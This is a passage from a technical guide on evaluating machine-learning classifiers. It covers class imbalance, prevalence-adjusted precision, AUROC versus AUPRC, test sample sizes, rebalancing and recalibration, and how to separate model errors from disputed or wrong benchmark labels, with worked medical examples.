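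The formula is easier to use as odds. The odds that an alarm is correct equal the odds of disease multiplied by r/(1 − s), which for this model is 0.90/0.05 = 18. At 1% prevalence the odds of disease are 1 to 99, so the odds that an alarm is correct are 18 to 99. For half its alarms to be correct at that prevalence, the model would need a specificity of 99.1% with the same recall. At 0.1% prevalence it would need 99.91%.

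Precision from a test set with artificial proportions has to go through the same calculation. On a set that is half diseased, the X-ray model's precision is 95%, yet at 1% prevalence it is still 15%. *Horses or Zebras?* points out that developers first try new diagnostic tests on such half-and-half samples because they cost least, and that the tests often fail in the general population. (The post's footnotes swap two names: the positive predictive value of medical papers is precision, and their sensitivity is recall.)

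The calculation also assumes that recall and specificity stay the same when prevalence changes. In a screening programme the disease may be at an earlier stage and harder to see, so the tester should measure recall on screened patients where possible. If the prevalence at a new site is unknown, a developer can sometimes estimate it from unlabelled cases, and can meanwhile report precision for a range of plausible prevalences.

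### What the common measures show

The table shows several measures for the X-ray model and for the program that labels everyone healthy. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and specificity. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR/(P + R), and is low if either is low. To measure total harm, we assume that a false alarm counts as 1 and a missed case as 50.

| Measure | Model at 10% prevalence | Model at 1% | Model at 0.1% | "Always healthy" at 10%, 1% and 0.1% |
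|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.5% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 90%, 99%, 99.9% |
| Balanced accuracy | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 50% throughout |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0 throughout |
| Cost per 1,000 patients | 545 | 100 | 55 | 5,000, 500, 50 |

At 1% prevalence, the useless program has higher accuracy than the model, although the cost shows that the model prevents four-fifths of the harm. At 0.1%, using the model at its present threshold has a higher cost than doing nothing. Balanced accuracy doesn't show this, because it weights recall and specificity equally at every prevalence. F1 does fall, but a value of 0.03 isn't enough to judge whether the model is worth using. F1 also leaves out healthy patients correctly cleared, and it weights precision and recall equally even when one matters more in the application.

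Expected cost connects the score to a decision. Elkan's rule is to choose, for each case, the action with the lowest cost on average, given the probability of each class. If correct decisions cost nothing, that means flagging a patient whose probability of disease is at least

C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

If a missed case is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%. At 0.1% prevalence, only 1.8% of the model's alarms were correct, so on average they were not worth acting on. A higher cutoff for raising an alarm would produce fewer alarms, and a larger share of them would be real cases of disease.

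Van den Goorbergh and colleagues use a related measure, net benefit. It equals TP/N − (FP/N) × t/(1 − t), where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false alarms, N is the number of patients and t is the threshold. A threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine false alarms for each case found. Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero, so using a model with a negative net benefit is worse than treating nobody.

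Costs are easy to get wrong. Elkan gives the example of a German credit dataset whose table assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a loan to a good customer, 0 to refusing a bad one and 5 to lending to a bad one. But a bank that refuses a loan has the same cash whether the customer is good or bad, so both refusals should have the same entry. The table counts the lost opportunity of refusing a good customer as a cost, but measures the other entries from a different baseline.

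Costs can also differ from case to case. In Elkan's example of card fraud, the bank gains $20 by refusing a fraudulent payment and loses $20 by refusing a legitimate one. If it approves a payment, it loses the full amount if the payment is fraudulent and earns 2% of it if not. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment when the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, but should refuse a $50 payment only when the chance exceeds about 23%.

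### AUROC and the precision-recall curve

The remaining measures summarise a model's ranking over all thresholds. The precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold, and the area under it (AUPRC) is a popular alternative to AUROC. A random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 at any prevalence, but an AUPRC roughly equal to the prevalence.

Textbooks and tutorials commonly recommend AUPRC when positives are rare. AUROC counts false alarms as a share of healthy patients, and a 5% rate sounds low even when false alarms outnumber real cases by more than five to one. AUPRC uses precision, the share of alarms that are real cases, which is low when there are that many false alarms.

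McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the advice as a rule for comparing models. They show that the two areas can be written in almost the same form:

AUROC = 1 − E[FPR(t)]

AUPRC = 1 − P(y = 0) × E[FPR(t) / P(score > t)]

FPR(t) is the share of healthy patients who score above t, and E is the average over t, with t set to each diseased patient's score in turn. The important difference is that AUPRC divides by P(score > t), the share of all patients who score above t. That share is small at high thresholds, so false alarms near the top of the ranking reduce AUPRC much more than those lower down. AUROC weights them all equally.

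Suppose a model ranks 20 patients, and the two diseased ones come second and tenth. Its AUROC is 0.75. Moving either of them up one place, past a healthy patient, raises it to 0.78. The AUPRC, calculated as the average precision at the two diseased patients' positions, starts at 0.35. Moving the tenth patient to ninth raises it only to 0.36, but moving the second patient to first raises it to 0.60. McDermott and colleagues prove that this pattern holds in general, at any prevalence. The choice between the measures should therefore depend on which errors matter, which can't be determined from rarity alone.

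Because AUPRC gives more weight to the top of the ranking, it can favour some groups of patients over others. If disease is common in one group and rare in another, the highest scores and the corrections that raise AUPRC most come mostly from the first group. McDermott and colleagues simulated groups with prevalences of 5% and 1% and repeatedly kept the change that most improved either AUROC or AUPRC. Using AUROC improved the ranking in both groups, while using AUPRC favoured the 5% group and, in the more realistic version of the simulation, made the ranking in the 1% group worse.

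Their evidence from real data is weaker. They trained models on four public datasets, with sex and race as the groups, and found mixed results where the groups had similar prevalences. The bias grew with the difference in prevalence (a rank correlation of 0.905), but the effect was mild. The differences in prevalence were also smaller than in the simulation.

They also searched more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that repeated the common advice. Of these, 167 cited no source for it, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. Many papers confuse showing how a model will perform with choosing between models. A precision-recall curve can be the better way to show a hospital how many false alarms to expect, but the area under it is still a poor way to choose between models.

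McDermott and colleagues argue persuasively that the rarity of a class doesn't by itself determine whether AUROC or AUPRC is the better measure. But AUROC isn't neutral either, because it averages over thresholds that no hospital would use, including those that flag half of all healthy patients. Once we know how a model will be used, measuring its performance at the intended threshold is more informative than either AUROC or AUPRC.

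| Decision | Measure to rely on |
|---|---|
| Compare models before anyone knows how they will be used | AUROC |
| Follow up a fixed number of top-ranked cases, such as candidate drug molecules | Precision and recall at that number, with AUPRC as a summary |
| Miss almost no cases, as in early cancer screening | Specificity at the required recall, with AUROC as a summary |
| Decide whether to treat each patient, with known costs | Expected cost or net benefit, plus calibration |
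| Recognise many classes that matter equally | Balanced accuracy or macro F1, with results for each class |

Anyone who reports precision, F1 or AUPRC should also report the prevalence and which class counts as positive. *Tipping the Balance* (Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues, 2026) lists an AUPRC of 0.97 but an AUROC of only 0.70 for a model of survival in sepsis, using data in which 92.6% of patients survived. These figures make sense only if survival is the positive class, in which case a random ranking would have an AUPRC of about 0.93.

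### How many rare cases a test needs

No measure can make up for a shortage of cases. Suppose the test set contains 20 diseased patients and the model finds 18. Recall is 90%, but the usual approximation of two standard errors either side runs from 77% to 103%, which is impossible. Wilson's interval works better for small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.9, n = 20 and z = 1.96, the 95% confidence interval runs from 70% to 97%, so the model may miss anywhere from 3% to 30% of sick patients. Adding 10,000 healthy patients to the test would not change this interval.

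A test with no failures also leaves some uncertainty about the true failure rate. If that rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives an upper limit of about 3/n, because ln 0.05 is close to −3. This is called the rule of three. If the model finds all 300 diseased patients in a test set, the tester can say with 95% confidence that it misses no more than about 1% of such patients.

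The trials must be independent, so five X-rays of one patient do not count as five. Huge datasets can be tiny in this sense. Chauhan, Kumar and Lohani (2027), in *BhopalMLS*, present a laser scan of streets in Bhopal, India, with 1.2 billion labelled points. Twelve of its 62 classes nevertheless contain five objects or fewer, and six contain just one, so the team merged them into broader classes. For a class with five objects, recognising all five would still leave an upper limit of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45%, on the failure rate. (The 3/n shortcut is too rough for so few trials.)

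A tester should first calculate how many positive cases the test needs. If the expected recall is r and the acceptable margin of error is h, the test needs about 1.96² × r(1 − r)/h² positive cases. Dividing that number by the prevalence gives the number of patients to recruit at random.

| Aim | Diseased patients needed | Total at 10% prevalence | Total at 1% | Total at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
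| Recall near 90%, within 10 points | 35 | 350 | 3,500 | 35,000 |
| Recall near 90%, within 5 points | 140 | 1,400 | 14,000 | 140,000 |
| Recall near 90%, within 3 points | 385 | 3,850 | 38,500 | 385,000 |
| No misses, to rule out a miss rate above 1% | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |

These are minimum numbers. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of 14,000 people has about an even chance of containing fewer than 140 diseased patients, and recruiting 16,000 makes a shortfall unlikely. A model is also likely to pass the test in the last row of the table only if its true miss rate is well below the limit being tested. With a true miss rate of 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss, and with a rate of 0.1%, it has a 74% chance.

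If recruiting patients at random is too expensive, the tester can recruit extra diseased patients to measure recall, measure specificity on a random sample of healthy patients, and calculate precision from the formula. The extra patients must resemble those the model will be used on. For example, testing a screening model on advanced cases from a specialist clinic would make its recall look too high.

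At 1% prevalence, uncertainty from the healthy sample affects precision more than uncertainty in recall does. In the original test of 900 healthy patients, the 95% interval for specificity is about 93.6% to 96.4%, which alone puts precision between 12% and 20%. The uncertainty in recall, from 84% to 96%, changes precision only between about 14% and 16%.

### Four ways to handle imbalance in training

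The simplest choice is to train on the data as they are and then move the threshold. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues tried this on 3,369 premenopausal women with ovarian or nearby tumours, 20% of them malignant. At a threshold of 50%, their logistic regression model found 31% of the cancers in the test set, with a specificity of 96%. Lowering the threshold to 19.2%, the prevalence in the training data, gave about the same results as three rebalancing methods, with recall between 69% and 75% and specificity between 74% and 78% across all four.

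Reweighting multiplies the loss on each rare case, so mistakes on it count for more. Copying a case has the same effect as doubling its weight. Elkan showed that a learner with a threshold of 0.5 can be made to behave as if its threshold were p* by multiplying the number of negative examples, or their weight, by p*/(1 − p*). For a threshold of 1/51, each healthy patient gets a weight of 1/50, which is the ratio of the cost of a false alarm to the cost of a missed case.

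The formula also gives the cost ratio that a given rebalancing implies. At 1% prevalence, equalising the classes multiplies the number of healthy patients by 1/99, which amounts to treating a missed case as 99 times as costly as a false alarm. The developer may not notice making this choice. Elkan advises against rebalancing for Bayesian classifiers and decision trees because it changes them little. It is better to learn from the data as given and account for the costs afterwards, when making decisions.

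Resampling changes the data themselves. Random undersampling discards common cases until the classes are equal, which at 1% prevalence means throwing away 98 of every 99 healthy patients. Random oversampling duplicates rare cases instead. SMOTE (Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique) makes new ones, as van den Goorbergh and colleagues describe:

1. Take a case from the rare class and find its k nearest neighbours in that class, usually five.
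2. Choose a neighbour and subtract the case's features from the neighbour's.
3. Multiply the differences by a random number between 0 and 1.
4. Add the result to the original case.

For example, a patient might be aged 60 with a 20 mm tumour, and a neighbour aged 70 with a 40 mm tumour. If the random number is 0.3, the synthetic patient is 63 and has a 26 mm tumour. The method suits continuous measurements, but Andersen and colleagues warn that it can create unrealistic patients when it interpolates between categories or between laboratory values that constrain each other. Developers must split the data before resampling, and resample only the training set. Otherwise, a synthetic training case may be interpolated from two test patients.

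Logit adjustment leaves the data alone and changes the model's scores. A neural network gives each class a raw score, or logit, then exponentiates the logits and scales them to add up to one. *Long-Tailed Partial Label Learning via Dynamic Rebalancing* (2023) gives the correction, which is to subtract the logarithm of each class's frequency in training:

adjusted logit = logit − log P(y)

By Bayes' rule, this adjustment removes the effect of class frequency and leaves the evidence from the input. At 1% prevalence it multiplies the odds of disease by 99, so a probability of 5% becomes a score of 84%. With two classes, the ranking of patients stays the same, and a 50% threshold on the new score is equivalent to a 1% threshold on the old one. Menon and colleagues also build the adjustment into the training loss, where it can change what the network learns.

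The correction requires well-calibrated original scores, according to *Balanced Product of Calibrated Experts for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2022). The paper also notes that a developer can replace the training frequencies with any they expect in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) adds that the correction relies on the label-shift assumption. A handful of rare examples may represent their class too poorly to satisfy it.

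### Turning a balanced score back into a probability

A model trained on equal numbers of diseased and healthy patients gives probabilities for a population in which half the patients are diseased. The correction divides the model's odds by the odds of disease in the training data, then multiplies the result by the odds of disease among the patients the model is used on. At 1% prevalence, a score of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, becomes odds of 1 to 99, which is a 1% chance of disease. A score of 0.9 becomes an 8% chance, and a score of 0.99 becomes a 50% chance.

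For undersampled data, *Computational analysis of mRNA expression profiling in the inner ear* applies an equivalent formula to a classifier of genes:

p′ = βp / (βp − p + 1)

Here p is the model's score and β is the share of negative cases the developer kept, 1/99 in the example. Elkan proved the general version, which covers a label shift between any two prevalences.

*Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction* (Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, 2024) tested a correction of this type in simulations and on data from a large stroke trial. The corrected models were generally much better calibrated than those using resampling alone, and their AUROC was the same.

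### Does rebalancing help?

Omitting the correction can do serious damage. In the ovarian study, AUROC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without rebalancing, but the rebalanced models' estimates of cancer risk were much too high. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured this with the calibration intercept, the amount to add to a model's log-odds to make its average prediction right. It was close to zero for the models trained on the original data and between −1.32 and −1.50 for the logistic regression models trained on rebalanced data. If doctors had referred women for specialist surgery at a predicted risk of 30% or more, the rebalanced models would have had a negative net benefit.

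Most of this error is predictable. The training data contained 518 cancers and 2,177 benign tumours, so equalising them should inflate the log-odds by ln(2,177/518), or 1.44. In the simulations with 1% prevalence, the expected inflation is ln 99, or 4.6, and the intercept was −4.5 or lower. A simple correction brought the intercept back to about zero in nearly all cases. But SMOTE, and to a lesser extent random oversampling, also made the predictions too extreme, and shifting every prediction by the same amount doesn't fix that.

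In *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024) extended the simulations to six algorithms and found exceptions. At 2% prevalence, every form of rebalancing improved the AUROC of support vector machines (which look for a boundary with a wide margin between classes) and random forests (which average many decision trees), but lowered that of XGBoost (which builds trees one after another). Rebalanced models generally overestimated risk. After recalibration, support vector machines and random forests trained on undersampled data were sometimes slightly better overall than those trained on the original data, and so were random forests trained on oversampled data.

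Andersen and colleagues then examined ten clinical datasets covering 605,842 patients, with outcomes such as diabetes, heart disease and death in intensive care. They compared models trained on the original data with models trained on data resampled to make the classes equal in size. The median AUROC fell by 0.002 with oversampling, 0.004 with undersampling and 0.01 with SMOTE. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between predicted probabilities and outcomes (lower is better), rose by between 0.029 and 0.080.

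In data where 4% of people had undiagnosed diabetes, rebalancing the classes by undersampling left XGBoost's AUROC at 0.83, so the model ranked people as well as before. But its Brier score rose from 0.027 to 0.184. Its risk estimates were now much worse than predicting a 4% risk for everyone, which would have scored 0.038.

The one clear gain in AUROC came from a random forest that predicted low blood sugar in intensive care, where 1.85% of 3.7 million measurements were positive. Undersampling raised its AUROC from 0.88 to 0.91 and lowered its AUPRC from 0.22 to 0.19, so the ranking got better overall but worse near the top. Whether this is an improvement depends on how many alarms the nurses can answer. The forest trained on the original data was also poorly calibrated, which fits Carriero and colleagues' finding that random forests can benefit.

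These results are a strong reason to train clinical risk models on the original data first and to rebalance only if tests show that it helps. Milder rebalancing might still help, because Andersen and colleagues tested only equal class sizes. The results are also weak evidence about large neural networks that label images, where the developer may care more about recognising each class than about exact probabilities.

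### Rare objects in three-dimensional scans

Savva, Kyrkou and Theocharides (2026), in *Loss Landscape Topology Reveals Why Simple Baselines are Competitive*, trained networks to label every point in a laser scan. They compared plain training with ten ways of changing the loss to counter imbalance. The most common class has 641 times as many points as the rarest in DALES, a set of aerial scans, and 56 times as many in S3DIS, a set of indoor scans.

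They scored each class by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of points the model correctly assigned to the class divided by the number of points that belong to the class or that the model assigned to it. False alarms and misses both lower the score. The table gives results on the aerial scans, where a class is rare if it has less than 6% of the points.

| Training method | Rare points labelled as common | Common points labelled as rare | IoU for poles | Mean IoU |
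|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 12.8% | 0.15% | 72.3% | 80.0% |
| Mild reweighting (inverse power) | 10.4% | 0.19% | 74.3% | 80.9% |
| Full reweighting (inverse frequency) | 1.6% | 1.6% | 40.2% | 67.8% |
| Balanced softmax (class frequencies in the loss) | 1.9% | 1.5% | 38.9% | 68.1% |

Full reweighting found almost all the rare points, as intended, but it also multiplied the errors on common points by ten. Because common points far outnumber rare ones, those errors greatly reduce precision on the rare classes. If rare classes made up 1% of all points, for example, their precision would fall from 85% to 39%. Reporting only recall for the rare classes would hide this drop and make the change look like a great success.

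The mild method weights each class by its frequency to the power −0.1. This gives poles, the rarest class, only about twice the weight of ground, the most common class. Full reweighting gives poles 641 times the weight of ground. Chauhan and colleagues chose an approach between these two methods for their Bhopal scans, with weights based on the square root of inverse frequency. Buildings have about 270 times as many points as fences in those scans, so a fence point gets about 16 times the weight of a building point.

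Balanced softmax, nearly the worst method on the aerial scans, was the best on the indoor scans, with a mean IoU of 64.8% compared with 63.1% for plain training. With a second type of network, the best method beat plain training by 2.4 points on the aerial scans and 3.3 on the indoor ones. Specialised losses can therefore help, but a developer cannot assume that the best loss on one dataset will not hurt performance on another.

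Some of the smaller differences may not come from the weights. One of the ten methods uses a formula that, with the published setting and so many points, gives every class practically equal weight, yet it scored 1.5 points below plain training on the aerial scans. Most comparisons rest on a single training run, although Savva and colleagues repeated plain training and the best method on each dataset with three more random seeds and found the same order.

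They suggest that severe imbalance leaves only a narrow region of good solutions, and that strong reweighting pushes the network out of it. Their measurements fit that idea but don't establish it, since the two datasets differ in much more than imbalance. One indoor class, ceiling beams, had an IoU of zero under plain training and all ten alternatives, a failure that can't be inferred from a mean of 63%.

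## Ambiguous classes: separating model errors from disputed labels

A model may confuse two classes even when it has plenty of examples of both. Suppose a new version of the X-ray model has to tell pneumonia from fluid caused by heart failure, and its answers often differ from the test labels. The model may be wrong, the label may be wrong, or the image may not show enough for anyone to decide. Google's guide for developers points out that people make mistakes but can also reasonably disagree about an ambiguous case.

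This kind of confusion has four main causes, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | How to recognise it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled examples | Careful annotators agree with one another but not with the label | Correct the labels, starting with the test set |
| Badly drawn classes | Annotators agree on what the input shows but not on what to call it | Rewrite the definitions, merge classes or allow several labels |
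| Information missing from the input | Annotators disagree until they see more, such as a second scan | Collect better inputs or let the model abstain |
| Weak model | Annotators agree with one another and with the label, using only the model's input | Improve the training data or the model |

Choosing the wrong fix wastes money and can do harm. A larger model trained on wrong labels may reproduce the errors more closely, and relabelling won't help when an image lacks the information needed to determine its class.

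### The lowest error any model can reach

Even the best possible classifier, which picks the most probable label for each input, makes mistakes on ambiguous cases such as the X-rays with a faint shadow. Its error rate is the Bayes error:

Bayes error = 1 − E[max P(y|x)]

The maximum is over the labels y, and E is the average over inputs. With two classes, the Bayes error is E[min(η, 1 − η)], where η is the probability of one of them for a given input.

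A set of 1,000 items might contain 800 clear items and 200 ambiguous ones, each with two possible labels that have probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. A fresh annotator labels each item once. The best model would match that annotator on all 800 clear items and, on average, 120 of the ambiguous ones, for an expected accuracy of 92%. A second annotator, whose answers vary in the same way, would match the first on an average of only 800 + 200 × (0.6² + 0.4²) = 904 items, or 90.4%. The model therefore appears to outperform a human only because it always gives the more common label. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which labels are so uncertain that an expert may score no better than someone labelling at random.

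A model's accuracy on one set of sampled labels can exceed the limit by luck, even though its expected accuracy cannot. *ProbabilityBench* (2026) separates the two by using tests with exactly known label probabilities. With 500 items in the example above, the best model's score has a standard deviation of about one percentage point, so a score of 94% would not be surprising. A score well above the limit on a large test suggests that the estimated limit is wrong or that the model has seen the test labels.

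The limit also depends on who or what supplies the label. If the test uses a majority vote, the more popular answer wins more often as the number of annotators grows:

| Annotators per item | Best expected accuracy against their majority vote | Average estimate of the Bayes error from their votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 0% |
| 3 | 93.0% | 4.8% |
| 5 | 93.7% | 6.0% |
| 51 | 98.5% | 7.9% |

The last column comes from replacing η with the share of votes for one label. This underestimates the true 8% because a small group of annotators often agrees by chance, which makes an ambiguous item look clear. If the label comes from a laboratory test and 60% is the real chance of disease, the best model reaches only 92% accuracy, however many people vote.

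### From relabelling to a repair

A tester can find the cause of a confusion in five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of test cases, and a separate sample of the model's errors. Only the random sample can show how common each problem is. Rechecking only the errors biases the result, because corrections to them can only raise the model's score.
2. Ask about five people to label each case without seeing the original label or the model's answer. They should first use only the model's input, then the fuller record.
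3. Measure how well they agree.
4. Look in the confusion matrix for pairs of classes that the model confuses in both directions.
5. Choose the repair that fits the cause, then measure again.

For the third step, percentage agreement can mislead when one class dominates. Cohen's kappa corrects the agreement between two annotators for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. With equally common classes, the 90.4% agreement in the example gives a kappa of 0.81. If each annotator instead assigned the more common class to 95% of items, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, and the same 90.4% would give a kappa of about zero. Fleiss' kappa extends the measure to more than two annotators.

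*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* used Fleiss' kappa to measure how much dermatologists agreed with one another on skin images that both they and neural networks tended to misclassify. Kappa was 0.275 on these images and 0.456 on the control images. If wrong labels fully explained the misclassifications, the dermatologists should have agreed on the right answer.

For the fourth step, suppose the X-ray model gives these results on 100 cases of each disease:

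| Correct label | Predicted pneumonia | Predicted heart failure | Predicted tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 76 | 22 | 2 |
| Heart failure | 20 | 78 | 2 |
| Tumour | 25 | 3 | 72 |

The model confuses pneumonia and heart failure about equally in both directions, which suggests that the classes overlap. It often labels tumours as pneumonia but rarely does the reverse, which may mean that tumours were rare in training. The direction of the errors is only a clue, because ambiguous classes can also produce one-sided errors. In the example with 200 ambiguous items, the best classifier gives them all the same label, so its 80 errors all go in one direction.

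Model confidence can also help separate model errors from disputed labels. Şimşek, Hall and Sagun (2022), in *Understanding out-of-distribution accuracies through quantifying difficulty of test samples*, averaged the predictions of several networks and measured how evenly the average spread probability over the classes. When the networks confidently agree on a class other than the label, the label may be wrong, or the networks may all rely on a spurious correlation, for example by calling a plane over the sea a ship. When the average is spread over several classes, the image often lacks clear features of any class, though an OOD detector may wrongly flag such an image as OOD.

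Merging two classes makes sense only if whoever uses the output would act the same way in both cases. Merging pneumonia and heart failure would raise accuracy from 75% to 89% without changing any predictions, but the model would be less useful because the two diseases need different treatment. Whether to merge tree trunks and poles in a laser scan also depends on how the output will be used.

### How many benchmark labels are wrong?

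Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, searched ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. They used models to flag suspicious labels, then showed each flagged example to five online workers, though they checked only a sample from the two largest sets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three workers accepted it. On average, the workers rejected 51% of the flagged labels, which implied that at least 3.3% of all labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.1% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches.

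The workers rejected 2,916 of the 50,000 labels in ImageNet's validation set, but only 1,428 of those had a clear replacement. Of the other images, 597 fit both the original label and the model's suggestion, 293 fit neither, and 598 produced no majority among the workers.

Experts then reviewed 1,934 images, spending 67 seconds on each label compared with the workers' five. They rejected 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the others, or about 20% overall. However, when the experts' categories are weighted by the share of flagged images, the suggested label was right and the original wrong in only about 5% of images. Both labels were right in another 10% or so. Much of the 20% therefore comes from allowing only one label per image.

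Correcting the label errors barely changed the ranking of 34 models on the full test set. But on the mislabelled images alone, it moved the large network NASNet from first place to 29th and the small ResNet-18 from last to first. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large models learn the annotators' systematic mistakes. They calculate that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if about 9% of the test images were mislabelled, rather than the actual 2.9%.

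That comparison is partly circular. No prediction can match both the old label and the new one, so a model that matched more of the old labels had fewer chances to match the new ones. The proposed corrections also came from a ResNet-50, and this favours similar networks. The study is strong evidence that test sets contain errors, but weaker evidence that small models are better where labels are noisy. Testers should still compare label quality between sites, because worse labels at a new hospital can look like a drop in the model's performance.

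### ImageNet with several correct answers

Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) addressed the single-label problem in *Are we done with ImageNet?*. They collected candidate labels from six models. They chose these models because the models' suggestions covered 97% of the labels that five experts had given to 256 images. If all the models agreed with an image's original label, the team kept that label. They sent the other 24,889 images to annotators, five for each labelling task, who judged whether each candidate label applied.

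The result was 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 images because they had no labels left. Under the new scoring rule, a prediction is correct if it matches any of the image's labels.

By this rule the original labels were only 90.0% accurate, and two models from that time scored slightly higher, at about 90.5%. Some classes, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", were impossible to separate. Others often appeared together. A photograph of a desktop computer usually also shows a monitor and a keyboard, so a model choosing at random among the correct labels would match the original "desktop computer" label about 30% of the time. Two strong models matched it 71% of the time, because they had learned which of the correct labels the original labelling process tended to choose. This raised their scores on the original labels.

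The new labels also have limits. Nobody rechecked images where the models agreed with the original label, so any mistakes the models shared with the original labels remain. Non-experts also couldn't distinguish some similar animals. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) used a related method on 10,000 images, asking annotators to choose a label for each distinct object. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) lists relabelling projects that covered 20%, 40% or all of the validation images, so their error rates are not directly comparable.

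### Estimating the limit from human votes

CIFAR-10H is the best-known collection of human disagreement about images. To build it, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (*Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, 2019) asked 2,571 online workers to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 into its ten classes, such as cat, dog and truck, and collected 511,400 judgements, about 51 per image. Networks trained on the full distribution of votes classified 84.5% of other CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 83.5% for networks trained on single labels. On the test set least similar to CIFAR-10, the figures were 51.4% and 49.4%.

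*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) found that people agreed on the labels of most images, with over 80% of the images having an uncertainty score below 0.1. It also found that as models improved, a growing share of their remaining errors were on images whose labels people disputed.

These votes give a poor estimate of the Bayes error. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration*, grouped the ten classes into animals and everything else. An existing image model made errors on only 0.05% of the test images, below the minimum error rate estimated from the votes. The original labels came from searches for full-size photographs, but Peterson's workers saw versions of only 32 by 32 pixels, so their votes measured how hard the tiny pictures were for people to classify rather than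 how uncertain the labels were.

Ushio and colleagues correct the votes using one reliable label per item. They sort the items by their share of votes, fit the non-decreasing curve that best predicts the reliable labels, and calculate the Bayes error from the fitted probabilities. The method works if people rank the items correctly, even when their stated doubt is too high or too low. Well-calibrated probabilities can still give the wrong Bayes error. For example, if two equally common classes are perfectly separable, a constant probability of 50% is well calibrated but implies a Bayes error of 50%, when the true value is zero.

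Rare classes need a different limit. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, extended the approach to AUROC and to balanced error, which is one minus balanced accuracy. At prevalence π, the lowest balanced error is:

E[½ min(η/π, (1 − η)/(1 − π))]

Suppose 2% of screened patients have a faint shadow on their X-ray, half of those have the disease, and nobody else does. The Bayes error is 1%, which a model can reach by calling everyone healthy. But flagging every patient with a shadow finds all the disease and has a balanced error of 0.5%.

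Estimates of unavoidable error can still vary widely. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) concludes that at least about 33% of the error on GoEmotions, a set of comments labelled by emotion, is unavoidable. For the most accurate model in one comparison, the estimated share was 39% with a conservative estimator and practically 100% with another. A tester should therefore report a range, the number of annotators and the method.

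### Skin conditions that a photograph cannot settle

In medicine, disagreement affects many more cases. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) tested four classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions from ordinary photographs. Several dermatologists had ranked the possible conditions for each case. The usual method gives a condition one point for first place, half a point for second and so on, then treats the condition with the most points as the truth.

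Stutz and colleagues instead generated 1,000 plausible sets of probabilities for the conditions in each case, based on the dermatologists' rankings and an assumed level of trust in them. They then measured how often a classifier's top three predictions included the most probable condition. In one case, the main candidates were melanoma and haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels. A classifier that left melanoma out of its top three was right for 70% of the sets, while one that included both conditions was right for all of them.

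The top diagnosis was seriously uncertain in at least a quarter of the cases. Overall accuracy varied by up to 4% between the best and worst versions. When the test also required the second and third predictions to match, accuracy fell sharply and the ranking of the classifiers changed. Grouping the conditions into low, medium and high risk improved certainty on average, but many cases still had evidence for more than one risk level.

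In an informal review of the most disputed cases, two dermatologists attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images, and only a little to annotators' mistakes. The accuracy figures depend on how much one trusts the annotators, so Stutz and colleagues reported results for a range of trust levels.

### Resolve the disagreement or record it?

Some researchers treat disagreement as noise that experts should resolve. Their best argument is that many questions have a right answer, and some annotators are better at finding it. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (2025), an expert panel disagreed with the local pathologists' diagnosis in 14.9% of cases and with the dermatologists' in 33.5%. Counting every opinion equally would build avoidable mistakes into the test. In *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation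 Benchmarks* (2023), Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues applied the expert approach to six collections of skin images. They relied on confirmation by several dermatologists to remove irrelevant images and near duplicates and to estimate the rate of label errors.

Others argue that disagreement among experts is itself informative. Experts can correct careless mistakes by conferring, but discussion can't supply detail missing from a photograph. The melanoma panel was unanimous in only 53.5% of its 792 cases, and in 10 of 73 non-invasive melanomas. A single final label makes a narrow majority look the same as a unanimous verdict, although a doctor might treat those patients differently. *The problem with the 'truth'* makes this argument for endometriosis, where scans, surgical reports and tissue tests often conflict, and proposes labels that record the spread of expert opinion.

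Adjudication makes sense when further evidence can settle the answer, such as when reading a serial number or diagnosing a disease that a tissue test will confirm. If a task has no single right answer, such as judging whether a comment is offensive, it makes more sense to keep the disagreement. The same is true when the second possibility matters, such as when listing possible diagnoses from a photograph.

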